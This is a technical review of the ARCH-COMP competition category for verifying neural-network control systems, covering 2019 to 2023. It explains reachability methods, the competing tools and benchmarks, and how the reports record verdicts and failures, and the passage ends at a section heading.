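# Scaling record of the ARCH-COMP neural network control systems verification category, 2019 to 2026

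## The verification problem and how the competition reports results

In a neural network control system, a neural network steers a physical system, called the plant, such as a car, a pendulum or a quadrotor. At regular intervals, sensors measure the plant's state (its positions, speeds and angles), and the network turns the measurement into a control input such as an acceleration or a torque. The plant moves under that input until the next measurement, which feeds the new state back into the network. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement from every permitted starting state, including those never tested.

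Research tools have been tested on this problem every year since 2019 in the artificial intelligence and neural network control systems (AINNCS) category of ARCH-COMP, the friendly competition of the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. A benchmark is a plant together with its controllers and requirements. An instance is one controller and one requirement, and the tool must decide whether the requirement holds.

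### The closed loop

Sasaki and colleagues write the systems as x′(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)), where x is the state, x′ its rate of change, f a known function and u the network's output. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, used since the first edition, the state has six variables: the position, speed and acceleration of a lead car and of the car following it. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the follower's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and its output is an acceleration command for the follower.

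The network does this every 0.1 seconds, an interval called the control period. One evaluation of the network plus the motion that follows it is a control step. The command stays constant between evaluations, which is called sample-and-hold. At about 30 metres per second, the follower travels about three metres before the command can change.

The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The follower starts between 10 and 11 metres, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Both cars start with zero acceleration. These starting states make up the initial set. The lead car then brakes, and a tool must prove that the gap never falls below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed during the next 5 seconds. This period is the horizon, here 50 control steps. The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres and the required distance is initially about 52, so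 the cars start at least 26 metres farther apart than required.

The cruise control requirement is a safety property, meaning that the system must avoid unsafe states at every moment up to the horizon. A reach property requires the system to arrive in a given set of states. In the unicycle benchmark, a simple car model must enter a small goal box within 10 seconds from every state in the initial set. A reach-avoid property combines the two. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must stay clear of a square obstacle for 6 seconds and be inside a goal square at the end.

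Safety and reaching properties differ in difficulty for a tool that computes sets. Safety requires that the computed set miss the unsafe region at all times. Reaching requires that the whole set fit inside the goal at a single moment, so a set slightly too wide fails even if every real trajectory arrives. The unicycle reaches its goal only at the last moment, so JuliaReach's developers evaluate their set at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the final time interval, which gives a tighter result.

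### One control step of reachability analysis

Simulation cannot settle these questions, because the initial set contains infinitely many states and testing some of them doesn't prove that the others behave correctly. Numerical simulation also introduces rounding and integration errors. Most of the competing tools instead use reachability analysis, which moves a whole set of states forward at once. One control step goes as follows.

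1. Start from a set that provably contains every state the system can occupy at the current measurement. At time zero this is the initial set.
2. Enclose the network: compute a set that contains every output the network can produce for any state in the current set.
3. Move the plant: compute a tube of sets that contains every motion of the plant over the control period, for any of those states combined with any of those outputs held constant. Compare the tube with the requirement. The tube matters because the cars could come too close between two measurements.
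4. Take the end of the tube as the new current set and return to the first item.

The computed set is an overapproximation, meaning it contains every state the system can reach and usually others. If this set avoids the unsafe states, so does the system, which makes the method sound.

Each part of the loop makes the computed set larger than the true one. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. For inputs from −1 to 1, the lowest straight line above the function passes through 0.5 at an input of zero, where the true output is 0. A tool that bounds the unit with that line therefore includes outputs that never occur, and this happens at many neurons. The plant's equations seldom have an exact solution, so tools typically replace the motion with a polynomial plus an error interval. The tool then stores the result in a convenient shape, which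 covers some states that no trajectory reaches.

The excess then compounds, because the next step starts from a set that includes impossible states. The network's outputs for those states include commands that would never occur in operation, and the plant model uses them to compute the following set. Two small calculations show how quickly this can make a proof fail.

### Illustration (a): the wrapping effect

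The undamped oscillator x1′ = x2, x2′ = −x1, with no network, rotates the (x1, x2) plane, so a square of starting states turns but never changes size. If a tool encloses the turned square in a new upright box every second and continues from that box, each box must be cos 1 + sin 1, or about 1.38, times as wide as the last. After 20 steps the box is about 640 times as wide as at the start, although the true set has not grown.

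Boxing more often widens the final box. With a new box every 0.1 seconds, the width grows by a factor of only 1.095 per step, but 200 such steps multiply it by about 74 million. Boxing once, at the end, multiplies the width by at most 1.41.

This toy example is close to a real benchmark, TORA, in which a rotating arm must steady a cart on a spring. TORA's equations include x1′ = x2 and x2′ = −x1 + 0.1 sin(x3), the same oscillator with a small added force. One of its controllers acts once a second for 20 seconds, and every state variable must stay between −2 and 2. Under the boxing scheme, the initial half-width of 0.05 would grow to about 32 over the 20 steps, and verification would fail by the twelfth step at the latest.

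*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect directly in results from OVERT, a tool for systems that move in discrete time steps. On a single pendulum, its developers got much tighter sets when they boxed the set only four times over the run instead of at every step. On the unicycle the same change made little difference, so wrapping is not always the main source of excess. Tools now mostly avoid plain boxes. A zonotope, a shape built from sums of scaled vectors, can turn along with the rotation and loses no precision on a linear plant like the oscillator.

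### Illustration (b): lost correlation

An example is a plant with one state variable x that updates as x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next state. With the controller u = −0.5x, each step halves the state, so if x starts between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

A tool that calculates the ranges of x and u separately correctly finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the two ranges to get −1.5 to 1.5. This allows x = 1 to occur together with u = 0.5, a command the controller never issues in that state. The computed range therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, while the true range halves. After ten steps, the true range has shrunk about a thousandfold and the computed one has grown 58-fold.

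This failure is specific to feedback. The controller stabilises the plant only because its output depends on the state, and a tool that discards this dependence treats the output as a disturbance. Tools can avoid this by keeping the output as a function of the state. If a tool represents the output as u = −0.5x + e, with an error e no larger than 0.01 in magnitude, the next range is −0.51 to 0.51, which is nearly exact. Several of the competing tools use a version of this idea. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network with linear functions of the state and combines those functions symbolically with its model of the plant.

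In TORA, the arm's speed changes only through the network's output, and its angle changes only through its speed. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, record that uncertainty in these two variables grows quickly in a set-based analysis. JuliaReach verified the benchmark that year only after its developers cut the initial set into 240 smaller boxes and analysed each one separately. Splitting helps because most sources of overapproximation shrink faster than the box does. It also adds a lot of computation, since halving a box along each of n dimensions leaves 2ⁿ boxes to analyse.

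### Verified, falsified and unknown

A tool returns "verified" if it proves the property for the whole initial set, "falsified" if it finds a violation, and "unknown" if it does neither.

Overapproximation can directly support only the first of these. When the computed set touches the unsafe region, the overlap may be due entirely to the overapproximation. In 2020 the tool NNV could not guarantee safety on the cruise control benchmark because its computed ranges for the actual and required distances overlapped. A year later NNV separated the two ranges and proved the same controller safe from the same initial set, which showed that the earlier overlap came from overapproximation.

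Falsification needs only one trajectory that violates the specification, so it usually takes little computation. In 2026, JuliaReach took 825 seconds to verify the less robust of the two double pendulum controllers. It falsified the more robust one in 0.4 seconds, starting from a single corner of the initial set.

Tools differ in how they establish a violation. JuliaReach runs its set-based analysis from the chosen starting point, because an ordinary simulation could be wrong. CORA simulates random runs, then confirms any violating run with reachability analysis. In 2022 its developers accepted simulation alone on some benchmarks, as the run logs in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, show. The difference probably changes few verdicts for these small, smooth systems and short runs.

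Some early "unsafe" entries deserve more suspicion. In 2020 and 2021 NNV's developers reported that VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, was unsafe for all eight combinations of initial climb rate and pilot model they tried. In 2022 NNV proved three of those eight cases safe.

A verdict also applies only to the mathematical model that was analysed. The tool immrax cannot handle sample-and-hold, so its developers assume that the network reacts continuously. Under that assumption the single pendulum violates its requirement, while the other three tools verify it with the control period in place. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, attribute disparities on the single pendulum and attitude control benchmarks to this difference. The attitude control result is unclear, however, because the 2026 table marks immrax's result as falsified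 and the accompanying text describes it as verified. The choice of model also affected OVERT's analysis of TORA. When its developers replaced the system's differential equations with one-second time steps, the controller no longer stabilised it.

A "verified" result holds only for the stated time horizon. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) note in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* that every tool in the first edition analysed a fixed number of control periods. They suggest searching for a set that the system never leaves, which would give a guarantee for all time, but add that the search may not terminate because reachability for nonlinear plants is undecidable. No algorithm can answer every such question, so some results would remain unknown even with perfect engineering.

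### The purpose and rules of the competition

Twenty-eight tools entered seven ARCH-COMP categories in 2020, according to the abstract of that year's repeatability evaluation, in which organisers checked whether they could rerun the submissions. The neural network category, AINNCS, has stayed small, with three to five tools an edition.

The organisers do not rank the tools. They say they aim to present the range of existing solutions more broadly than a normal research paper could, since a paper has to offer a new technique. Participants agree on the benchmarks in a web forum open to anyone who registers. According to the reports, this takes compromise, and the final choice may suit some tools better than others. Developers tune their own tools for each benchmark, choosing the precision settings and the number of splits. The results therefore show how a tool can perform when its developers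 tune it, and give little indication of how it would perform on an unfamiliar problem with default settings.

The category complements VNN-COMP, the Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which tests networks in isolation. A typical VNN-COMP problem is to check whether every input in some region leads to an acceptable output, and a tool has to enclose the network's outputs only once. In AINNCS it must do so at every control step, over a set that its earlier errors have already enlarged. The networks are correspondingly small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers according to Sasaki and colleagues. Tools can analyse some much larger networks in isolation.

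### How the reports record timeouts and crashes

Each tool in the 2026 report has a table that lists each instance with a mark for verified, falsified or unknown and a run time in seconds. None of the four tables has a mark for a timeout. Five of their 68 rows are marked unknown.

| Tool | Instance | Time beside "unknown" | Further detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | Double pendulum, less robust controller | 5.6 s | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify it |
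| CORA | Spacecraft docking | 95.0 s | Computed set "explodes over time"; simulations look stable |
| CROWN-Reach | "Balancing" (apparently the CartPole benchmark) | 6.5 s | No discussion |
| JuliaReach | Quadrotor | 9.5 s | Verified in 10 s for a far smaller initial set |
| JuliaReach | Spacecraft docking | 7.5 s | Verified in 7 s for half the velocity range |

The run times are short, at most 95 seconds, whereas CROWN-Reach spent 3,466 seconds on an instance that it did verify. An unknown in this table thus mainly means that the analysis lost precision and ended, or its developers gave up on it, with a set too large to prove anything. The two JuliaReach times almost certainly do not measure an attempt at the full problem, because they match the times that the developers quote for the reduced initial sets.

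CORA's developers handled a similar case differently. They verified CartPole only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension, and their table marks the result as verified, with an asterisk on the benchmark's name. A reader who counts marks would credit CORA with a proof and JuliaReach with none, although both tools proved the property for part of the initial set.

The early reports describe failures in prose. The 2019 report often lists "currently no results" for an entry, sometimes with a reason. NNV ran out of memory on one benchmark because its plant analysis kept splitting the set in what looked like an infinite recursion. It failed on another because that version accepted only one control input. Verisig has three empty entries with no reason given. The 2020 report also describes failures in prose. NNV ran out of memory on the unicycle as the sets grew, and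 ReachNN* ran out of memory on the twelve-variable airplane. NNV ran out of memory on the unicycle again in 2021.

None of these entries is a timeout that the organisers imposed under a common limit. Until 2022, each team ran its tool on its own machine, and some allowed very long runs. In 2020, OVERT's developers let a unicycle analysis run for 17 hours and 45 minutes to cover 21 time steps. Where a run needed too much computation, the team may have reported a shorter horizon instead. NNV's airplane analysis that year covered 13 of the 20 control steps in 501 seconds.

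The reporting format changed gradually. In 2022, POLAR's developers, who were newcomers, supplied a table with the letters Y, U and N beside each run time, and CORA's team printed logs that end in a verdict. NNV's developers listed the four benchmarks they could not verify in a sentence. By the report of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2023), when the tools first ran on a shared server, CORA had a full table that separated simulation time from proof time, while the results for JuliaReach and NNV were still described in prose.

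The uniform tables of 2026 are easier to compare, but they omit some information that earlier reports gave in prose. A tool's table has no rows for instances that its developers did not submit or could not handle. CROWN-Reach has no row for spacecraft docking, and immrax has six rows in total. JuliaReach has no row for the navigation benchmark's standard controller, which the tool cannot verify, according to the text.

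## 2019 to 2021: the first benchmarks and the first tools

Seven tools took part in the first three editions, and only NNV entered every time.

| Edition | Tools | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig | Cart-pole, adaptive cruise control, Sherlock-Benchmark-7, TORA, unicycle |
| 2020 | NNV, OVERT, ReachNN*, VenMAS | Cruise control, TORA and unicycle stay; VerticalCAS, single pendulum, double pendulum and airplane join; cart-pole and Sherlock-Benchmark-7 leave |
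| 2021 | JuliaReach, NNV, Verisig | The same seven as in 2020 |

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) report in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that each tool verified fewer than two benchmarks on average in the first edition. That count includes two cases in which a team replaced the controller with one its tool could process. Sherlock, however, verified four of the five benchmarks. Three of those four came from the Sherlock team's own collection, where TORA and the unicycle first appeared as Sherlock-Benchmark-9 and Sherlock-Benchmark-10.

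### The small benchmarks that lasted

All seven benchmarks of 2020 were still in use in 2026. Five of them have the following dimensions.

| Benchmark | State variables | Controller | Control steps | Width of the initial set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50 of 0.1 s | 20 m and 1 m in the two positions, 0.2 m/s in the two speeds |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | 20 of 1 s | 0.1 in every variable |
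| TORA, two further controllers | 4 | 3 layers of 20 | 10 of 0.5 s | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 50 of 0.2 s | 0.05 in position, 0.01 in heading and speed |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks, each 5 layers of 20 | 10 of 1 s | 4 feet in altitude |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Network trained to imitate an optimal controller | 20 of 0.05 s | 0.2 in angle and in speed |

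Of the five benchmarks, adaptive cruise control has the most variables but the simplest dynamics. Each car's acceleration lags behind its command, changing at a rate of twice the difference between the commanded and actual values, minus 0.0001 times the speed squared. The plant would be linear without the speed term, which is only 0.09 at 30 metres per second. This near-linearity probably explains why adaptive cruise control was the benchmark on which most early tools had some success. The organisers had built controllers with 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers, but the competition has used only the one with 5.

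In TORA, the controller has little influence over the cart. The arm acts on the cart only through the term 0.1 sin(x3), which can change its acceleration by at most 0.1, while the spring initially pulls with a strength of 0.6 to 0.7. The cart starts at a position between 0.6 and 0.7 with a velocity between −0.7 and −0.6. In 2019 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues required the states to stay between −1 and 1. The 2020 edition widened the limits to ±2, so Sherlock's 2019 proof covers a stricter requirement than any later proof.

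TORA's two further controllers must instead bring the cart's position and speed into a box 0.3 wide in each dimension within 5 seconds. The 2020 and 2021 reports give results for these controllers but don't define them. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues supplied the definition in 2022. They describe both networks as having sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but the result sections call one "ReLU-tanh" and the other "sigmoid".

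The unicycle is a point that moves in the direction it faces, and the network sets its acceleration and turning rate. It starts about 10.5 units from the origin and must end in a box around the origin that is 1.2 by 0.4 in position and 0.12 wide in heading. The dynamics are nonlinear because they multiply speed by the cosine or sine of the heading. A disturbance of at most 0.0001 also acts on the acceleration.

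The single pendulum benchmark is an inverted pendulum, a ball on a rigid beam that falls over unless the network applies the right torque. The model sets gravity to 1 instead of 9.8. The pendulum starts 1.0 to 1.2 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 during the second half of the one-second run. Three tools showed in 2020 that it narrowly fails this requirement. By 2024 the organisers had lowered the largest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175, and all five tools that year verified the benchmark. The result changed from falsified to verified because the problem changed, so it is not evidence that the tools improved.

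### Sherlock, Verisig and NNV in 2019

A neural network is not an equation that ordinary reachability software can process, and the three tools in the first edition handled this problem differently.

Sherlock replaces the network with a polynomial and an error margin. At each control step it proceeds as follows.

1. It evaluates the network at sample points in the current set of states and fits a polynomial to the outputs.
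2. It bounds the largest gap between the polynomial and the network over the whole set. For ReLU networks this is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Here each such variable records whether one neuron is on or off. Sherlock alternates this global search with a faster local one that follows gradients.
3. It passes the plant's equations, with the polynomial plus the error margin as the command, to Flow*, a reachability tool that encloses the motion in Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial with an error interval attached.

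The polynomial is a function of the state, so it preserves the stabilising link between state and command. A straight-line fit was accurate to within 0.12 on cruise control, and quadratic fits to within 0.03 to 0.09 on the other three.

Sherlock took 19.2 seconds on TORA, with 88% of the time spent on the network and 9% on Flow*, which handled the plant. It took 329.3 seconds on the unicycle, with 97% spent on Flow*. Either the network or the plant could therefore be the bottleneck, even among problems with four state variables. Sherlock also took 41 seconds on Sherlock-Benchmark-7, a three-variable system with a cubic term, which was dropped from the competition after 2019. For cruise control, its published sets cover lead-car positions from 90 to 91 metres and took under 4 seconds to compute. Covering the full 20-metre range in such pieces would take up to 80 seconds.

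Verisig turns the network into a differential equation. The method works for the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that some networks use instead of ReLU. For a neuron with input z, the function g(t) = σ(zt) has g(0) = 0.5, satisfies g′ = z·g·(1 − g), and equals σ(z) at t = 1. Solving this equation for one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's output. The tanh function works the same way, with g′ = z·(1 − g²) and g(0) = 0.

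Verisig turns each layer of the network into a set of differential equations and each move to the next layer into a jump. This produces a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps. Verisig joins this system to the plant and passes the combined model to Flow*, so the same kind of set describes the whole loop.

The method excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero and satisfies no such smooth equation. Verisig's team therefore retrained the cruise control and cart-pole networks with tanh neurons. Their cruise control proof covers 1/640 of the required initial set: one metre of lead-car positions, half a metre of follower positions and a quarter of each car's speed range. The team notes that it could verify the rest in pieces of similar size.

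Their cart-pole result shows why that benchmark disappeared. Its network has two outputs, and the larger one determines whether the cart is pushed left or right at full strength. When the computed set contains states on both sides of the switch, the tool has to follow both pushes, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Verisig split its initial set into 100 parts and spent an average of 947 seconds on each, about 26 hours in total, to prove that the system stays safe for half a second. The set covered the full range of pole angles and speeds, but only a hundredth of the combined range of cart positions and velocities. At that rate, the full initial set would have taken about 110 days. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues concluded that no feasible method then existed for hybrid systems with neural network controllers.

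NNV uses star sets to enclose a network's possible outputs. A star set consists of a centre, some basis vectors, and linear constraints on how much of each vector may be added to the centre. Applying a layer's weights transforms the centre and vectors exactly and leaves the constraints unchanged. When the input to a ReLU neuron can be either positive or negative, NNV's exact method splits the star in two, with one part for the positive inputs, which ReLU keeps, and one for the negative inputs, which it sets to zero. With k such neurons, there may be up to 2^k stars.

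The approximate method keeps a single star and adds a new coefficient y for the neuron's output. For an input x between −1 and 1, y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which define the smallest triangle containing the true function.

NNV calls CORA, a reachability toolbox that later entered the competition itself, to analyze the plant. In 2019 NNV's team presented reachable sets for cruise control and TORA without stating a verdict, and had no results for the other three benchmarks. A loss of correlation between the states and the commands would explain NNV's later failures on TORA and the unicycle, and the enclosure of the network was probably not the weak point. NNV's developers say only that overapproximation caused the failures.

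### Exact encodings and replacement networks in 2020

Three newcomers joined NNV in the second edition, and two of them did not primarily compute reachable sets.

VenMAS, from Imperial College London, encodes the entire run as one mixed-integer linear program. The constraints describe the network and the plant at every step, and a further constraint holds only if the requirement is violated. Any solution is therefore a counterexample, and if there is none, the system is safe. For ReLU networks and piecewise-linear plants, the method always gives the right answer in principle, up to numerical error, so it returns "unknown" only when it runs out of time.

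Most of the benchmarks did not fit VenMAS directly, so its team replaced the differential equations with discrete steps and trained small neural networks to approximate terms such as the sine. The 2020 report by Johnson and colleagues gives no bound on the error these replacements introduce. The proofs for TORA, the unicycle and the single pendulum therefore hold for the approximate models, but not necessarily for the original systems.

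OVERT, from Stanford, also works in discrete time, but its treatment of the plant is sound. It bounds each smooth function in the equations above and below with piecewise linear functions, then solves the combined problem with the same kind of program. It can chain several steps before computing an explicit set, which limits the wrapping effect.

ReachNN* approximates the network with a Bernstein polynomial. For a function on the interval from 0 to 1, a Bernstein polynomial of degree d is a weighted sum of the function's values at d + 1 evenly spaced points. The error is at most L/(2√d), where L is the function's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope. Constructing the polynomial requires only function values, so the method works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. Flow* then analyses the resulting polynomial system.

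Halving the error bound takes four times the polynomial degree. The number of sample points also grows quickly with the number of inputs. At degree 2, one input requires 3 points, but the twelve inputs of the airplane benchmark require 531,441, and ReachNN* ran out of memory on that benchmark. The tool divides the state space into parts and uses a graphics processor to tighten the error estimate. When that isn't enough, it trains a new network to imitate the original with a smaller Lipschitz constant, and verifies the new one.

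The four tools obtained these results on the small benchmarks in 2020.

| Benchmark | NNV | OVERT | ReachNN* | VenMAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | Unknown | Sets for 35 steps in 377 s, no verdict | Verified for a replacement network, 529 s | Verified, 28.8 s |
| TORA, first controller | Unknown, 230 s | Sets for 16 short steps in 10 hours, no verdict | Verified for a replacement network, 1,226 s | Verified, 34.9 s |
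| TORA, further controllers | Unknown, 221 s and 31.5 s, on reduced initial sets | No result | ReLU-tanh controller verified, 1,583 s | No support for tanh |
| Unicycle | Out of memory | Sets for 21 short steps, no verdict | No support for two outputs | Verified, 37.4 s |
| Single pendulum | Unsafe, 65.5 s | Falsified, 70 s | No result | Falsified, 0.3 s |

SAIL's *Results of the ARCH-COMP20 are out!* (2020), an announcement by the Imperial College team, reports that VenMAS solved five of eight benchmarks. The eight evidently include TORA's further controllers as a separate benchmark. VenMAS had the best record of the year, with answers on the four rows above and on VerticalCAS, most of them in under a minute.

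VenMAS's proof that the TORA states stay within ±2 must rest on a time step shorter than one second, but the report does not state the step. VenMAS's team used Euler's method, which moves the state along its current rate of change for a fixed time step h. On an undamped oscillator, this method enlarges the swing by a factor of √(1 + h²) per step. With a one-second step, the swing grows about a thousandfold over 20 steps, and the arm's force of at most 0.1 cannot stop it. OVERT's team saw this divergence when they tried a one-second step. Even a step of 0.1 seconds, which OVERT's team chose, would enlarge an uncontrolled swing 2.7 times over the 20 seconds. OVERT's ten hours of computing covered the first 1.6 seconds.

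The unicycle results raise a similar doubt. VenMAS proved that every starting state reaches the goal after 24 steps, and that some states have not reached it after 15. For each number of steps from 16 to 23, the solver hit the 1,800-second limit that the team had set. These are the clearest timeouts in the early record. If one step is the 0.2-second control period, 24 steps take 4.8 seconds, whereas the continuous system reaches the goal only at the end of the 10 seconds. The two models apparently behave quite differently, unless VenMAS's team used a longer step.

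ReachNN*'s results for cruise control and the first TORA network are for different controllers than the competition's. On the original cruise control network, its computed reachable set became extremely large within 10 of the 50 steps, while the replacement, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, passed verification. This result is useful to an engineer who can choose the controller, and it anticipated later work on training controllers for verification, but it doesn't show that ReachNN* could handle the original network. The published TORA plot also shows only six of the 20 control steps.

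### VerticalCAS and the choice of pilot response

VerticalCAS is the only discrete-time benchmark among the five, and its networks advise a pilot instead of steering directly. An aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it. Once a second, the system issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend" or "clear of conflict". The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and the active network scores the nine options. The altitude difference must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten steps. The benchmark uses four initial descent rates, from 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second.

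The pilot can respond to an advisory in several ways. After "do not descend", for example, the pilot of a descending aircraft may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Three options at each of ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences, and the requirement must hold for all of them. Because many tools could not cover so many cases efficiently, the organisers allowed them to assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. Combining four descent rates with these two rules gives the eight instances in recent results.

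VenMAS covered every pilot choice in 2020, taking between 1.3 and 4.2 seconds per descent rate. This benchmark suits its method because the motion is linear and already discrete. Other tools have since solved the eight instances with fixed rules, finding three safe and five unsafe.

| Initial descent rate | Every pilot choice | Middle rule | Worst rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 ft/s | Safe | Safe | Safe |
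| 22.5 ft/s | Unsafe at step 3 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 ft/s | Unsafe at steps 2 to 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | Unsafe at steps 2 to 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

In the 2024 edition, four tools agreed on all eight fixed-rule verdicts, and JuliaReach, which uses only the middle rule, agreed on its four.

The middle rule misses the violation in the second row. In VenMAS's counterexample, the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the pilot responds with the weakest permitted acceleration, g/4. The separation shrinks to 110.5 feet, then 100.1, then 97.7, which is a violation. Under the middle rule, the pilot uses 7g/24 at each step. The separations are then 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet, so the aircraft stays clear by less than three feet. A "verified" mark for this instance is correct under the middle rule, although the system violates the original requirement. The worst rule matches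 the full analysis at all four descent rates.

### JuliaReach in 2021

The third edition kept the benchmarks, so JuliaReach was the first new tool to be run on problems that other tools had already attempted. It represents sets as Taylor models for the plant and as zonotopes for the network.

1. JuliaReach converts the Taylor model of the current states into a zonotope.
2. It pushes the zonotope through the network. The weights act on it exactly. At a ReLU neuron whose input can have either sign, the tool replaces the function with a slanted band and adds one more vector to the zonotope. For inputs from −1 to 1, the band lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, which covers twice the area of NNV's triangle.
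3. It converts the resulting zonotope of commands back into a Taylor model.
4. It expands the plant's motion over the control period as a polynomial in time and in the starting state, with interval coefficients that account for rounding, and encloses the remainder.

The band is cruder than a star set but takes little computation. JuliaReach's developers attribute its precision over many control periods to careful conversions between the two kinds of set. The user chooses the polynomial's order in time, its order in the state, and an error tolerance. The team set these separately for each benchmark.

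JuliaReach verified cruise control for the whole initial set in half a second. The unicycle took 100 seconds, with the initial set split into 24 boxes. The team treated the disturbance as an unknown constant, although the benchmark doesn't say that it stays constant. This hardly matters, because a disturbance of that size can shift the vehicle by only about 0.005 over the run. For TORA's first controller, the proof over 240 boxes took 34 minutes, while Sherlock had taken 19.2 seconds in 2019 on the same initial set with tighter limits. The gap suggests that Sherlock's direct fit of a polynomial to the network suited this controller better than zonotopes did.

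The tool also falsified the single pendulum benchmark in half a second, and the double pendulum and airplane benchmarks in under a minute each. It found a violation of VerticalCAS in simulation under the middle rule. Johnson and colleagues include this in their count of three benchmarks verified and four falsified. No earlier tool had verified or falsified all seven.

Verisig was entered again, with two changes that reduce the wrapping effect. Preconditioning rewrites the set in coordinates aligned with its shape. Shrink wrapping moves the accumulated error interval into the polynomial part, where later steps can rotate and contract it. The Verisig team presented tight reachable sets for TORA's sigmoid controller and proved cruise control safe for a tanh network on part of the initial set, but gave no run times. Verisig still could not process ReLU, so it could not handle the other benchmarks.

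In 2021, NNV's team ran the plant analysis once with zonotopes and once with polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets. Both gave the same verdict on every benchmark, including TORA, which remained unknown. NNV's only gain over 2020 was its cruise control proof, which used plain zonotopes.

The times in these three editions are weak evidence about speed because the machines differed. In 2021 JuliaReach ran on a laptop processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, NNV on a faster one with 32, and Verisig on a 40-core server with 755. Sherlock's 2019 results came from a machine with 8 gigabytes, while ReachNN* used a graphics card. Settings also affect the times. In 2024 JuliaReach took 184 seconds for the same 240 TORA boxes, but it ran on the organisers' server with lower polynomial orders and a looser tolerance.

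The teams did not always solve the same problem either. Johnson and colleagues report that participants interpreted the requirement or the scaling of the network's output differently on two benchmarks, but don't say which. A scaling error would be serious in TORA, where the command is the first network's output minus 10. A tool that omitted the subtraction would apply a large constant torque to the arm and analyse a very different system from the benchmark.

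## 2022 and 2023: ten benchmarks, polynomial set methods and a shared server

CORA and POLAR joined JuliaReach and NNV for the fourth edition in 2022, and the competition grew from seven benchmarks to ten. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that the results "significantly outperform those of any previous year". They reported a success rate of 75%, up from 60% in 2021, although the benchmarks had become harder.

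The newcomers account for most of this. JuliaReach's verdicts on the seven older benchmarks were the same as in 2021, and NNV added proofs for one TORA controller and the three safe VerticalCAS cases. CORA settled nine of the ten benchmarks in its first year. It verified the unicycle in 4 seconds and TORA's first controller in 11, without the splitting that JuliaReach had needed for both in 2021. POLAR settled eight, and its team skipped VerticalCAS because the tool could not express some of that benchmark's dynamics.

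The new benchmarks were attitude control, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking, none of which Johnson and colleagues list for 2021. The attitude control and quadrotor problems match, including in network sizes and initial sets, the two examples that Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) used to test their tool in *POLAR*. These two problems probably entered the competition with POLAR, much as TORA and the unicycle had entered with Sherlock.

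### How polynomial sets keep the link between state and command

A zonotope can represent a linear dependence of the command on the state, which would be enough for the earlier controller u = −0.5x. But a neural network's output is nonlinear, so a zonotope has to cover the curvature with an independent error term, which later steps cannot cancel.

A zonotope is the set of points c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, where c is a centre, each g is a fixed vector and each factor α ranges from −1 to 1. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the factors. For example, the points (α, α²) form an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent because ordinary zonotopes are convex.

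Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, distinguish dependent factors, which can appear in several terms, from independent factors, each of which scales a single vector. When the state and the command share a dependent factor, the set captures how they vary together. Their method passes the set through the network one layer at a time.

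1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to the set, which introduces no error.
2. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input.
3. Fit a quadratic polynomial to the activation function between l and u. For sigmoid and tanh, a least-squares fit to ten sample points usually works best. For ReLU there is a closed formula.
4. Apply the polynomial to the set. The result is again a polynomial zonotope, with only a small loss of precision.
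5. Bound the gap between the polynomial and the activation function, and add it to the set with a new independent factor. For sigmoid and tanh, CORA samples the gap so densely that it can change by at most 0.001 between samples, then widens the bound by 0.001 on each side.

CORA then combines the set of states with the set of commands. The usual rule gives each set its own factors, as if the two were unrelated. Kochdumper and colleagues replaced it with a rule that keeps the factors the two sets share. The command becomes an extra state coordinate whose rate of change is zero, so the plant analysis moves the state and command forward together for one control period.

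### One sigmoid neuron, enclosed four ways

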